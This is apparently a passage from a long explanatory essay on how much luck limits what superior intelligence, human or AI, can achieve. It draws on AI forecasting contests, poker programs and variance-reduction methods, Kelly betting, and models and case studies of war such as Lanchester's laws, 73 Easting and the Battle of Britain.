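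Alexander's main evidence comes from those political questions. Someone who answers 50% to every sports question has a Brier score only 0.04 worse than the prediction market's. On Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, the same strategy scores 0.13 worse than the professionals. The professionals therefore improve on that strategy by about three times as much as the sports result would allow if it applied directly to their questions.

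This shows that the sports figure is not a general limit, but much of the difference may have little to do with skill. If only one in ten events in a set happens, a forecaster who answers 10% to every question scores 0.09, which is 0.16 better than answering 50%, without knowing anything about the individual events. The 0.13 also measures what professionals have already gained, not how much anyone else could still gain.

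### Alexander's three anchors

To estimate what is left, Alexander uses three comparisons, which he calls anchors. They share a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, scores 40 to 50. Each anchor assumes that the gain from the best humans to the best possible AI will match some gain that forecasters or machines have already made:

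- The first uses the gain from a simple statistical model to a prediction market in the 2010 study. On this assumption, AI forecasters would reach a maximum of 56.
- The second uses the gain from ordinary professionals to Samotsvety, which gives 65.
- The third uses chess. The best programs can now beat top players after giving up 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He treats three pawns as about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the difference between Samotsvety and ordinary professionals gives a maximum of about 85.

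Alexander then imagines a prediction market that puts an event at 50%. If the event is going to happen, an AI at the first maximum would on average put it at 54%, one at the second 56%, and one at the third 62%. The best possible AI would therefore improve on the market by 4 to 12 percentage points.

An average of 54% sounds barely different from 50%, but it could come from quite informative forecasts. Suppose that the AI moves half of the market's 50% questions up to 64% and the other half down to 36%, and that it is well calibrated. Among the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is

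0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. An average of 62% corresponds to forecasts of about 75% and 25%, and a Brier score of 0.19. A government that saw even odds of a neighbour invading would find it very useful to know whether its case belonged to the 75% group or the 25% group.

All three anchors are weak because the next gain need not be the same size as an earlier one. The second also relies on a doubtful number. Alexander's calculation gives Samotsvety a score of 50, based on a track record that the team published partly as an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With a score of 40, the calculation would add 5 instead of 15, and the maximum would fall from 65 to 45. The third anchor depends on the same gap, so it would shrink too.

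Using chess as an anchor comes close to assuming the answer. Chess has no hidden information or randomness, so a grandmaster falls short of perfect play only by making mistakes that a better player could avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor chose chess as their example of a task where machines can far outperform people, and the dispute is about whether forecasting world events is similar. Alexander admits that the reference points on the scale are rough, that some came from AI-assisted calculations, and that the true gain could be completely different if AI turns out much better or worse than earlier technologies.

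The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Reeves expects AI to be slightly superhuman, and a gain of 4 percentage points might qualify.

### A plateau or a crossing

If bots improve steadily, they will draw level with professionals at some point, whether they then stop or keep improving. A tie in 2026 is therefore what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if people were near the limit, but it would also occur if AI forecasters were on their way to becoming far better than any human. In July 2026, Alexander calculated that bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month on the same scale. He expected a good idea of whether they would surpass professionals within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

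Even a long tie between AI and the best humans might not prove that forecasters had reached the lowest possible error. A system that mostly copies market prices will stop improving when it matches the market, even if more accurate forecasts are possible. If professionals increasingly use AI, the gap between the human and AI teams could stay near zero while both become more accurate.

A tie between forecasters who disagree is in fact evidence that neither is at the limit. If two forecasts for the same question are a and b, the Brier score of their average is

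(score of a + score of b)/2 − (a − b)²/4

The average of two equally accurate forecasters' predictions therefore does better than either forecaster whenever they disagree. If one says 60% and the other 80% for an event with a true chance of 70%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.22, while their average has 0.21, which is better. Bots and professionals do disagree, so it must be possible to forecast better than either. But the guaranteed improvement is small, only 0.0025 for a typical disagreement of ten percentage points.

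The two teams also seem to disagree less than they used to. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them shrank from about 17 points wide to about 7, with a similar number of questions, so their scores on individual questions had evidently become much more alike. This could be because both teams are approaching the same limit with the same information, or because they read the same news and use the same AI tools.

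Other evidence suggests that forecasters could remove some of the remaining error. De Neufville reports that bots still can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability and can be overconfident. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and bot forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise doesn't show that 5% was a bad forecast, but if forecasters are wrong in the same direction every year, they could do better by shifting their forecasts the other way, so at least part of the error is epistemic.

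One argument for a lasting limit is that people react to predictions. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that carrying an umbrella doesn't prevent rain, whereas governments and companies adjust to one another's moves. It concludes that social and political forecasts will always be less accurate than weather forecasts. Reactions do make forecasting harder. If an intelligence agency publicly warns of an invasion, the attacker may call it off. But a forecaster can account for likely reactions or keep the forecast private. The argument gives a reason to expect a limit but doesn't show that human forecasters have reached it.

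The limit probably also varies by question. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a sufficiently able forecaster could work out. The outcome of a close election might instead depend on a scandal that nobody has discovered yet. An average score across both kinds of question could hide a large advantage on one kind.

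### What a ceiling would imply for other tasks

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander treats forecasting as a test of whether human ability is close to the maximum possible in other skills too. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, perhaps humans are also near the maximum in persuasion and research. If AI becomes far better than they are, people should expect the same in other skills.

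Reeves rejects the first half of this. He compares it to concluding that superintelligence wouldn't matter much because AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game in which players make no decisions. Randomness in events may limit how well anyone can forecast them, but mathematicians and programmers don't face that limit. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things and regards forecasting as the exception.

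The comparison is evidence against inferring a general limit on intelligence from a limit on predicting elections. But a forecasting ceiling could still restrict results in tasks that depend heavily on such predictions, such as investing or foreign policy. Reeves also limits his claim to the next couple of years and allows that a superintelligence might forecast far better than he expects.

Decisions often require a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. A government deciding whether to cut police budgets needs to know how the cut would affect crime, not just whether crime will rise. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought the best human forecasters were better than AI at conditional questions.

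### Small edges over many bets

An advantage too small to notice on one question can become large over many. Suppose a bettor wins 54% of even-money bets and always stakes 2% of their current money. After 100 bets, they will typically have gained about 15%, but they still have a 24% chance of being behind. After 1,000 bets, they will typically have about four times what they started with, and just over a 1% chance of being behind. This only works if the bets are independent, and even a bettor with an advantage can go broke by staking too much.

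Speed and low cost give AI an advantage even if its forecasts are no more accurate than a professional's. Alexander paid $8 for one AI forecast, which took five minutes. A team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

How far the gains can compound depends on whether other people will take the other side of the bets. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The founder said the AI couldn't multiply the money by the same factor again, because it had already taken most of the easy money and other people's bots were competing for the rest.

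## Poker

Poker players, like people who bet on world events, may need thousands of bets to show a small advantage. Poker is easier to study because its rules stay the same and websites have recorded millions of games. It also contains uncertainty that no intelligence can remove. After a fair shuffle, an honest player can know at most how likely each possible next card is.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular version, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages. Between stages, a player can fold (give up the hand and any money already bet), call (match the latest bet) or raise it. The pot goes to the last player who hasn't folded or, if several remain, to whoever can make the best five-card hand. In the no-limit version, players can bet all their chips. One player must make a bet, called the big blind, before seeing any cards. Players measure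 their winnings in big blinds to compare results between tables with different stakes.

### How repetition reveals skill

Suppose a player wins μ big blinds per hand on average, and the results of single hands scatter around that average with a standard deviation of σ. Poker players call this scatter *variance*. After n hands, the player's average total is μn. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the spread of the total grows more slowly, as σ√n. The chance of being ahead is therefore roughly

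P(ahead after n hands) = Φ(μ√n/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, so a reasonable value for μ is 0.05. With a spread of 9 big blinds per hand, the formula gives these results:

| Hands | Average winnings (big blinds) | Spread of winnings | Chance of being ahead |
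|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% |
| 130,000 | 6,500 | 3,245 | 98% |

At 30 hands an hour, the professional needs more than 300 hours to play 10,000 hands, and still has a 29% chance of having lost money by then. The number of hands needed to reach a given chance of being ahead is proportional to (σ/μ)², where μ is the player's average win per hand and σ is the standard deviation per hand. A player with ten times the edge would have a 98% chance of being ahead after 1,300 hands.

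Real players' results fit this formula well. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used records from an online poker site containing 456 million results, each for one player in one hand. They ranked regular players by their results over six months, then compared random samples of hands that the top 1% and bottom 1% played in the next six months. The top group won an average of 21 big blinds more per 100 hands, but it was behind in 43% of the comparisons based on 100 hands, 29% of those based on 1,000 and 4% of those based on 10,000. These percentages imply a spread of about 8.6 big blinds per hand for each player.

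The same records show how misleading a low R² can be. Players' win rates in the first six months explained only 2.2% of the variation in their win rates in the next six. The researchers also pooled the players into a hundred groups by their earlier results, so that the average group had about two million hands in the first period and one million in the second. The groups' earlier win rates explained 67% of the variation in their later ones. Pooling hides differences between members of the same group, so the 67% doesn't measure any individual's skill, but it shows that the results followed a stable pattern that luck had obscured. This kind of averaging isn't possible for things that happen only once, such as a child's school years or a decisive war.

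Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, tested whether the winners could be predicted. They used published rankings and earlier results to identify 720 skilled players among the 32,496 who entered the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. On average, the skilled players gained 30.5% on their entry fees and the others lost 15.6%. One tournament, the Main Event, accounted for 36% of the money. Without it, the skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

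The players on one of the six lists that Levitt and Miles used, 311 entrants who had won a World Series tournament in an earlier year, lost 14.3%, almost as much as the unskilled players. Beating hundreds or thousands of opponents in one tournament takes so much luck that a single victory is weak evidence of ability.

### Taking luck out of the score

Researchers who want to test a poker program against people can rarely play 130,000 hands. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly twice a strong professional's usual margin. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites this match as evidence that even 80,000 hands may be too few to distinguish players of considerably different skill.

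A method called AIVAT, which Neil Burch and colleagues introduced in *AIVAT* (2016), greatly reduces the number of hands required. Its first step is to subtract the luck of the deal:

adjusted winnings = actual winnings − Σ (v − v̄)

Here v is an estimate of how much the program's position is worth after a card appears, v̄ is the average of v over all the cards that might have appeared, and the sum covers every deal in the hand. Suppose one card in five would make the program's position worth 20 big blinds and any other card would make it worthless. The average is then 4 big blinds. AIVAT subtracts 16 from the program's score if a good card comes and adds 4 if it doesn't. It makes the same correction for the program's own random decisions, such as whether to bluff.

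The other step relies on the human not seeing the program's cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that the human would therefore have acted the same way if the program had held different ones. AIVAT can replace the result for the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it might have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each hand the way it did.

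These corrections average to zero even if the estimates of v are poor, so they favour neither side, though poor estimates remove less of the luck. In the original tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same confidence.

DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and Pluribus beat them at six-player tables.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error |
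|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (late 2016) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 48.6 | under 2.5 |
| Libratus (January 2017) | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

DeepStack's score before the correction was 49.2, so it had been slightly lucky. That score was just over four standard errors from zero, and the corrected score was more than 20. Using DeepStack's own estimates of v cut the standard deviation by 85%, which gives the same precision as playing about 44 times as many hands. The opposition was uneven, however. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and only the top three won prizes, which may have encouraged wild play. DeepStack beat those 11 by 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands, but its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant.

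Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opponents for longer. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that four players competed against it for 20 days for a share of $200,000 and finished a combined $1,766,250 in chips behind. Luck is very unlikely to explain such a large margin over so many hands, even without AIVAT.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its lead over the 13 professionals was slightly less than two standard errors, even with AIVAT. Without AIVAT, a spread of 9 big blinds per hand would have made the standard error about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, almost twice the win rate. Carnegie Mellon University describes a separate test in which two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands overall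 and by 2.5 against Ferguson, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. Facebook AI, which helped to build Pluribus, reports that professionals consider the program's margin against five humans decisive.

### Poker AI in 2025 and 2026

Specialised programs have since become ordinary training tools for poker players. The company GTO Wizard sells access to one that beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands across 150,000 hands.

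General language models play much worse. In March 2026, the company published a test in which 14 models, using no tools, each played 5,000 hands against its program. All lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 3. GPT-4, less than three years older, lost 136, about twice what a player would lose by folding every hand.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more on the table, but described its cards as having no pair.

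In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) reduced the losses of three models by 49–61% without retraining them. Their software reads the cards and the betting, then gives the model only the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard's program fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7, give or take about 2. Slumbot, another poker program, had lost 19.4 to the same opponent. Li and colleagues argue that the models already understand poker strategy but often apply the wrong principle. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the library also supplies information the models may lack, such as how often to raise with each starting hand.

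Newer language models have been playing each other in Game Arena, a public contest run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em. The contest ranks the models against one another, so it can't show how close any of them is to perfect play.

### A ceiling that isn't luck

The amount a player can win also depends on the opponent, and this would be true even if luck averaged out completely. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. If one player picks each move at random a third of the time, then any move by the other player wins, draws and loses equally often. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is

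(1/3)(1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) = 0

A superintelligence would break even on average against a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, and so would a child who always chose rock. The random player is using an *equilibrium mixed strategy*. "Mixed" means that the player chooses between moves with fixed probabilities, and "equilibrium" means that when both players use the strategy, neither can do better by switching to another. Such a strategy exists in every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

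In poker, an equilibrium strategy has to include bluffs. If a player bets 10 big blinds into a pot of 10 after the last card, the opponent must pay 10 for a chance to win 20. When a third of the player's bets are bluffs, a call wins 20 a third of the time and loses 10 the rest of the time, so the opponent gains nothing on average by calling or folding, however cleverly they reason. They could gain only by finding out which bets are bluffs, and the player prevents this by bluffing unpredictably.

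In two-player poker, one seat has an advantage, but the players swap seats after each hand, so over time nobody can beat an equilibrium player on average. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved the limit version of two-player hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. Their program's strategy is so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would be too short to reliably reveal a flaw. A superintelligence could expect to do little better than break even against it. The no-limit version remains unsolved and has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with just under 10¹⁴ in the limit version.

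This performance limit applies only against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Moravčík and colleagues measured how much a player could win from several leading programs by exploiting their errors. Their method used the exact probability of each action a program might take to search for a profitable reply. It won at least 330 big blinds per 100 hands from each of three programs from 2014 and 2016, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 75. It found no way to beat DeepStack, though one may exist.

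Equilibrium players leave much of this money unclaimed because they aim to avoid losing and don't adapt to the opponent. GTO Wizard's program won 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot. Someone who knew the exact strategy of Slumbot's 2016 version could have won at least 402. The two versions may differ, and a real opponent would have to work out the strategy from the hands it saw, but the comparison suggests that a player who learns an opponent's habits quickly could win much more than an equilibrium player does. Exploiting those habits is risky because the opponent can change them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper against someone who favors rock will lose if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

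The equilibrium guarantee also doesn't hold at a table of three or more, where two players' choices can hurt a third even if they aren't cooperating. And it doesn't cover the commission that poker sites charge, which averaged about 6.6 big blinds per player per 100 hands in Potter van Loon and colleagues' data. At that rate, two perfect players would both have lost money steadily. A good player can avoid this by choosing a table with weaker opponents.

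### Comparing poker with other games

The economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler put several games on one scale, using data from more than four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. Their method, which Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes, adapts the Elo ratings that chess players use. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

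1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. When luck matters more, the better player wins less often, so the ratings are closer together. The standard deviation of the ratings was over 170 in chess and no more than 30 in poker and skat. A player one standard deviation above an opponent would therefore expect to score about 73% in chess but at most 54% in poker.

The researchers simulated a game of half skill and half luck by replacing every other chess game in their data with a coin toss. The standard deviation fell to 45, still well above poker's, so they concluded that poker is more than half luck. But over about a hundred games, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent has roughly a 75% chance of winning more of them. By the same method, Go involves even more skill than chess, and the card game Mau-Mau involves far less than poker.

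Levitt and Miles found a similar number but judged poker more favorably as a game of skill. A skilled player finished higher than an ordinary one in the same tournament 54.9% of the time. In Major League Baseball, teams that had reached the playoffs the previous year won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. Few people would call baseball a game of chance, although the result of a single game is nearly as uncertain as which of the two poker players will finish higher.

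Ratings of this kind depend on the players as well as the game. Adults who play tic-tac-toe would all have almost the same rating, even though the game involves no luck. Potter van Loon and colleagues found a similar effect in poker. They count skill as dominant once the better player is ahead 75% of the time, as would happen if skill decided half of all matches and a coin toss decided the rest. This took about 1,500 hands when they compared the top and bottom 1% of players, but about 6,500 for the top and bottom 10%.

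Human ratings therefore can't establish the limit on how large an advantage a machine could have. DeepStack beat professionals by almost ten times the margin that strong professionals usually achieve. Even allowing for the weaker players in that match, people's ratings were evidently close together for reasons other than everyone having reached that limit.

### Turning an edge into money

A player's edge determines how much they win per hand, but how fast their money grows also depends on how much they stake. In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, worked out the fastest possible growth for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can still bet at fair odds, meaning odds at which someone without the tips would break even on average.

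Consider repeated even-money bets on a fair coin, with a tip that is right with probability p. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Measured in doublings per bet, the long-run growth rate is

G(f) = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The gambler's best growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals the number of bits of information, as Shannon defined them, that the tip carries about the coin. A perfect tip carries one bit and lets the gambler double their money with every bet, while a tip that is right half the time carries none. Kelly proved the general rule that, under fair odds, information can raise the growth rate of a bettor's money by at most the amount it carries about the outcome. No staking system can exceed this limit.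 A more intelligent bettor can do better only by obtaining more information or by getting more out of the evidence they already have.

The table shows what typically happens to $1,000 after 1,000 such bets if the tip is right 54% of the time.

| Share of money staked on each bet | Typical final amount |
|---|---|
| 2% | $4,060 |
| 8% (Kelly's optimum) | $24,600 |
| 16% | $950 |
| 25% | less than one cent |

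All four bettors have the same edge. The last one is ruined because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. After winning 25% and then losing 25%, a bettor has about 6% less than at the start. Yet this bettor has by far the highest *average* result of the four, about 400 million times the starting amount, because a few extremely lucky runs would produce enormous fortunes.

Small improvements in accuracy also have large effects. A bettor who is right 58% of the time has twice the edge of one who is right 54% of the time, but their money can grow four times as fast. If both choose the stakes that maximize growth, after 1,000 bets the more accurate bettor would typically turn $1,000 into about $380 million, and the other would turn it into $24,600. In practice, other people would stop offering fair odds long before then.

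Poker players decide how much of their money to risk when they choose which stakes to play for. If a professional wins an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand (μ), with a standard deviation of 9 (σ), their money grows fastest with a reserve of about σ²/μ, or 1,620 big blinds, provided they move to higher or lower stakes as the reserve changes. The money still typically takes about 45,000 hands to double. With half that reserve, typical growth falls to zero, and a professional who plays for even higher stakes will probably lose almost everything to weaker players.

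## Warfare

Unlike poker players, military commanders cannot be sure of the odds they face or the most they could lose. Many writers on war have concluded that even the best commanders have little control over events. If these writers are right, a superintelligent commander might depend on luck nearly as much as a human one.

### Friction and chance

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account in *On War*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1831. He held that everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. Rain can keep a battalion on the march for eight hours instead of three, or bog down a cavalry charge in mud. Such incidents are minor and mostly unforeseeable, but so many occur that an army always falls far short of its plan. Clausewitz called this *friction*, which an essay in War on the Rocks describes as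 what makes real war different from war on paper.

In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, the historian Beyerchen (1992) connected friction with chaos. He argued that Clausewitz understood war as a nonlinear system, in which effects can be far out of proportion to their causes. Clausewitz had written that a theory of war must balance passion, chance and political purpose, like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released above three magnets moves chaotically. Beyerchen thought that trivial events in war can likewise grow until they decide a battle, and that nobody can identify those events beforehand.

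The argument that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve in war relies on an analogy with physics. Physicists can measure how fast errors grow in a pendulum, but nobody has measured how fast the effects of a battalion's late arrival grow, or how often a competent staff corrects them before they matter.

Barry Watts, a former US Air Force officer, disputed the hope of some American strategists in the 1990s that better sensors and communications would remove most friction. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (revised edition, National Defense University, 2004), he traced friction to the limits of people's minds and bodies, to knowledge too scattered for anyone to collect in one place, and to the nonlinearity of combat. Better sensors don't relieve a commander's exhaustion, for example. Gardner (2024) similarly argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new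 technology appears to reduce some kinds of friction but makes others worse and may introduce new ones.

Watts also treated friction as relative, which leaves more room for intelligence. An army that can't get rid of its own friction can still win if the enemy has more.

### Chaos in a model battle

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found chaos in the strict sense in a simulated battle. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied a simple model with no randomness, and found that giving one side more troops could make that side lose. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, sets out its rules. A small, effective Blue force fights a larger and less effective Red one:

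| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in each time step | 1 for every 2,048 Red soldiers | 1 for every 512 Blue soldiers |
| Calls for reinforcements when | Red outnumbers it at least 4 to 1, or it is below 80% of its original strength | its lead is 2.5 to 1 or less, or it is below 80% of its original strength |
| Withdraws and loses when | Red outnumbers it at least 10 to 1, or it is below 70% of its original strength | its lead is 1.5 to 1 or less, or it is below 70% of its original strength |

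Reinforcements arrive 70 steps after the call, in groups of 300, and each side can have up to five groups.

When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red begins to win at about 2,800 soldiers and keeps winning with any larger force. But when Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's initial force rises from 700 to 1,800.

The thresholds explain how extra soldiers can do harm. If 1,120 Red soldiers face 450 Blue ones, Red's lead is slightly below 2.5 to 1, so it calls for help immediately and receives 300 soldiers at step 70. When Blue's first reinforcements arrive about 150 steps later, Red still has a lead of 2 to 1 and fights on. If Red starts with ten more soldiers, its lead is slightly above 2.5 to 1, so it doesn't call for help. Blue's reinforcements arrive around step 244 and cut Red's lead to about 1.5 to 1. Only then does Red call for help, but about ten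 steps later it reaches its threshold for withdrawal and loses, with 300 soldiers still on their way.

Dewar and colleagues showed that larger and more complex models can have the same problem. The problem matters to military planners even if they never expected a model to predict a real battle. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the study, notes that many modellers claim only that their models can show which of two weapons or forces is better. Such comparisons make no sense if adding strength can produce a worse result.

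Vinyard cautions that chaos in a combat model may or may not reflect chaos on a battlefield. The RAND model has no commander who could notice a problem and respond to it, much as Heninger's pinball calculation has no flippers. Both sides follow fixed rules, even when the results are foolish. In 1994 another analyst, Cooper, changed the withdrawal rule so that each side counted its reserves as well as the soldiers already fighting, and the reversals disappeared. A human commander could think of this change without help from a superintelligence.

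Adding chance to the model can also make its results more sensible. Vinyard let the effectiveness of the soldiers vary at random, ran each battle 1,000 times and calculated how often each side won. By his measure, this shrank the reversals about ten-thousandfold on average. Randomness elsewhere in the model sometimes made them worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, also found that the results depend on where modellers add randomness and how much. But with well-chosen randomness, more soldiers generally meant a better chance of winning, which a commander can use without being able to predict any particular battle.

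### Lanchester's square law

The RAND model takes its rule for losses from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Suppose that x soldiers fight y soldiers, and that every soldier can fire at any enemy. If a is the rate at which each of the x soldiers puts enemies out of action, and b is the rate for each of the y soldiers, then

dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

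Dividing one equation by the other shows that the quantity ax² − by² stays the same throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore proportional to its effectiveness but to the *square* of its numbers. If the first side fights until it has destroyed the second, its survivors number

√(x₀² − (b/a)y₀²)

When 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones, the larger side destroys the smaller and has 600 left. Each of the 800 would have to be 56% more effective to make the fight even. If both sides have 1,000 soldiers but one side's soldiers are 20% more effective, that side wins with about 410 left.

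A good general can achieve the same kind of result without a larger or more effective force. If 1,000 soldiers catch an equal force divided in half and fight each half in turn, they win with about 707 survivors.

The law has no luck in it, but a simple change puts some in. Let each casualty fall at random, with the odds that a side suffers it proportional to the number of enemies firing. A lead of 10% then has very different effects depending on the size of the battle:

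| Larger side | Smaller side | Chance that the larger side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 65% |
| 110 | 100 | 88% |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 99.99% |

Individual shots largely average out in a big battle, as hands do over a long poker career.

Johnson and MacKay (2015) describe a rival to the square law, Lanchester's linear law, which applies when soldiers fight one on one and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. Under that rule, 1,000 soldiers who defeat 800 would have just 200 left. The Dupuy Institute found little support for the square law in data from historical battles. Casualties in the table are also independent of one another, but in a real battle a storm or a misunderstood order can affect thousands of soldiers at once. Such bad luck doesn't average out within a battle, so a 10% lead is much less secure than the last row suggests.

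### The battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US cavalry regiment fought a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm at the Battle of 73 Easting. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier, and the Americans apparently hit another of their own vehicles by mistake.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) investigated this result using a computer reconstruction that tracked every vehicle minute by minute. The Americans had thermal sights that could see through the sandstorm, and their aircraft controlled the sky. The Iraqis made two basic mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles gave away their positions and provided almost no protection, since American shells went through both the sand and the tank behind it. Their forward observers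 also failed to warn the main force, so when the attack began, many crews were out of their vehicles. After weeks of bombing, the crews had learned to treat explosions as an air raid and run for shelter.

The researchers corrected the mistakes, removed the American advantages and fought the simulated battle again:

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
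| Iraqis dig in and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in, and Americans lack thermal sights | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of in tight formation | more than 25 |

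Skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Thermal sights were extremely valuable against tanks in plain view, but couldn't detect a tank hidden below ground. When the Iraqis avoided both mistakes, they lost only about 30 vehicles and destroyed most of the American force, even though the Americans kept all their technology and skill. Biddle concludes that the main effect of modern weapons is to make errors more damaging, so they widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference between two skilled ones.

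This suggests both a limit on what superior intelligence could achieve in battle and a large opportunity for it. A nearly faultless defender can deny a far better-equipped attacker an easy victory. But few armies are faultless, and avoiding the Iraqis' mistakes did not require predicting the future. The observers could have raised the alarm with one word over the radio. An AI that made sure every unit dug in and every sentry reported would help its side greatly, even if it made no forecasts.

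The simulation is limited evidence because it depends on its makers' assumptions and covers only one battle, in open desert. Biddle also cites results from the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where American units with the same model of tank almost always lost their regular mock battles against a highly practised opposing force whose equipment simulated the Iraqis' tanks.

The war as a whole also shows that a side can win without an accurate forecast of its losses. The coalition won overwhelmingly, and about 240 of its 795,000 troops died in the attack. Many of America's leading analysts had tried to forecast the losses, but the best published estimate was wrong by a factor of three and most were more than ten times too high.

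### Different decisions in the Battle of Britain

Nobody can rerun the summer of 1940, but Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, estimated how different German decisions might have changed the odds. Germany's air force, the Luftwaffe, was trying to win control of the skies over southern England, which both sides considered necessary for an invasion. The team used a method called weighted bootstrapping:

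1. Record the losses and the main target on each day of the real campaign.
2. Build an imaginary campaign by drawing days at random from this record, so that some days appear several times and others not at all.
3. Keep a running total of British fighter pilots. Subtract each day's losses and add 11 new pilots a day, counting each as 0.85 of an experienced one.
4. Count the campaign as a German victory if this total stays below a chosen threshold for ten days shortly before a date with suitable tides for a landing.
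5. Do this 10,000 times, then repeat the exercise with different odds of drawing each kind of day, to represent different German decisions.

Historians disagree about how close Britain came to losing, so Fagan and colleagues chose three thresholds. These gave Britain a 50%, 84% or 97.7% chance of winning the campaign as the two sides actually fought it. The table shows how each chance changes with the German decisions.

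| German decisions | From 50% | From 84% | From 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't switch to bombing London in September | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Never target London, and attack airfields more | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Start earlier, never target London and attack airfields more | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

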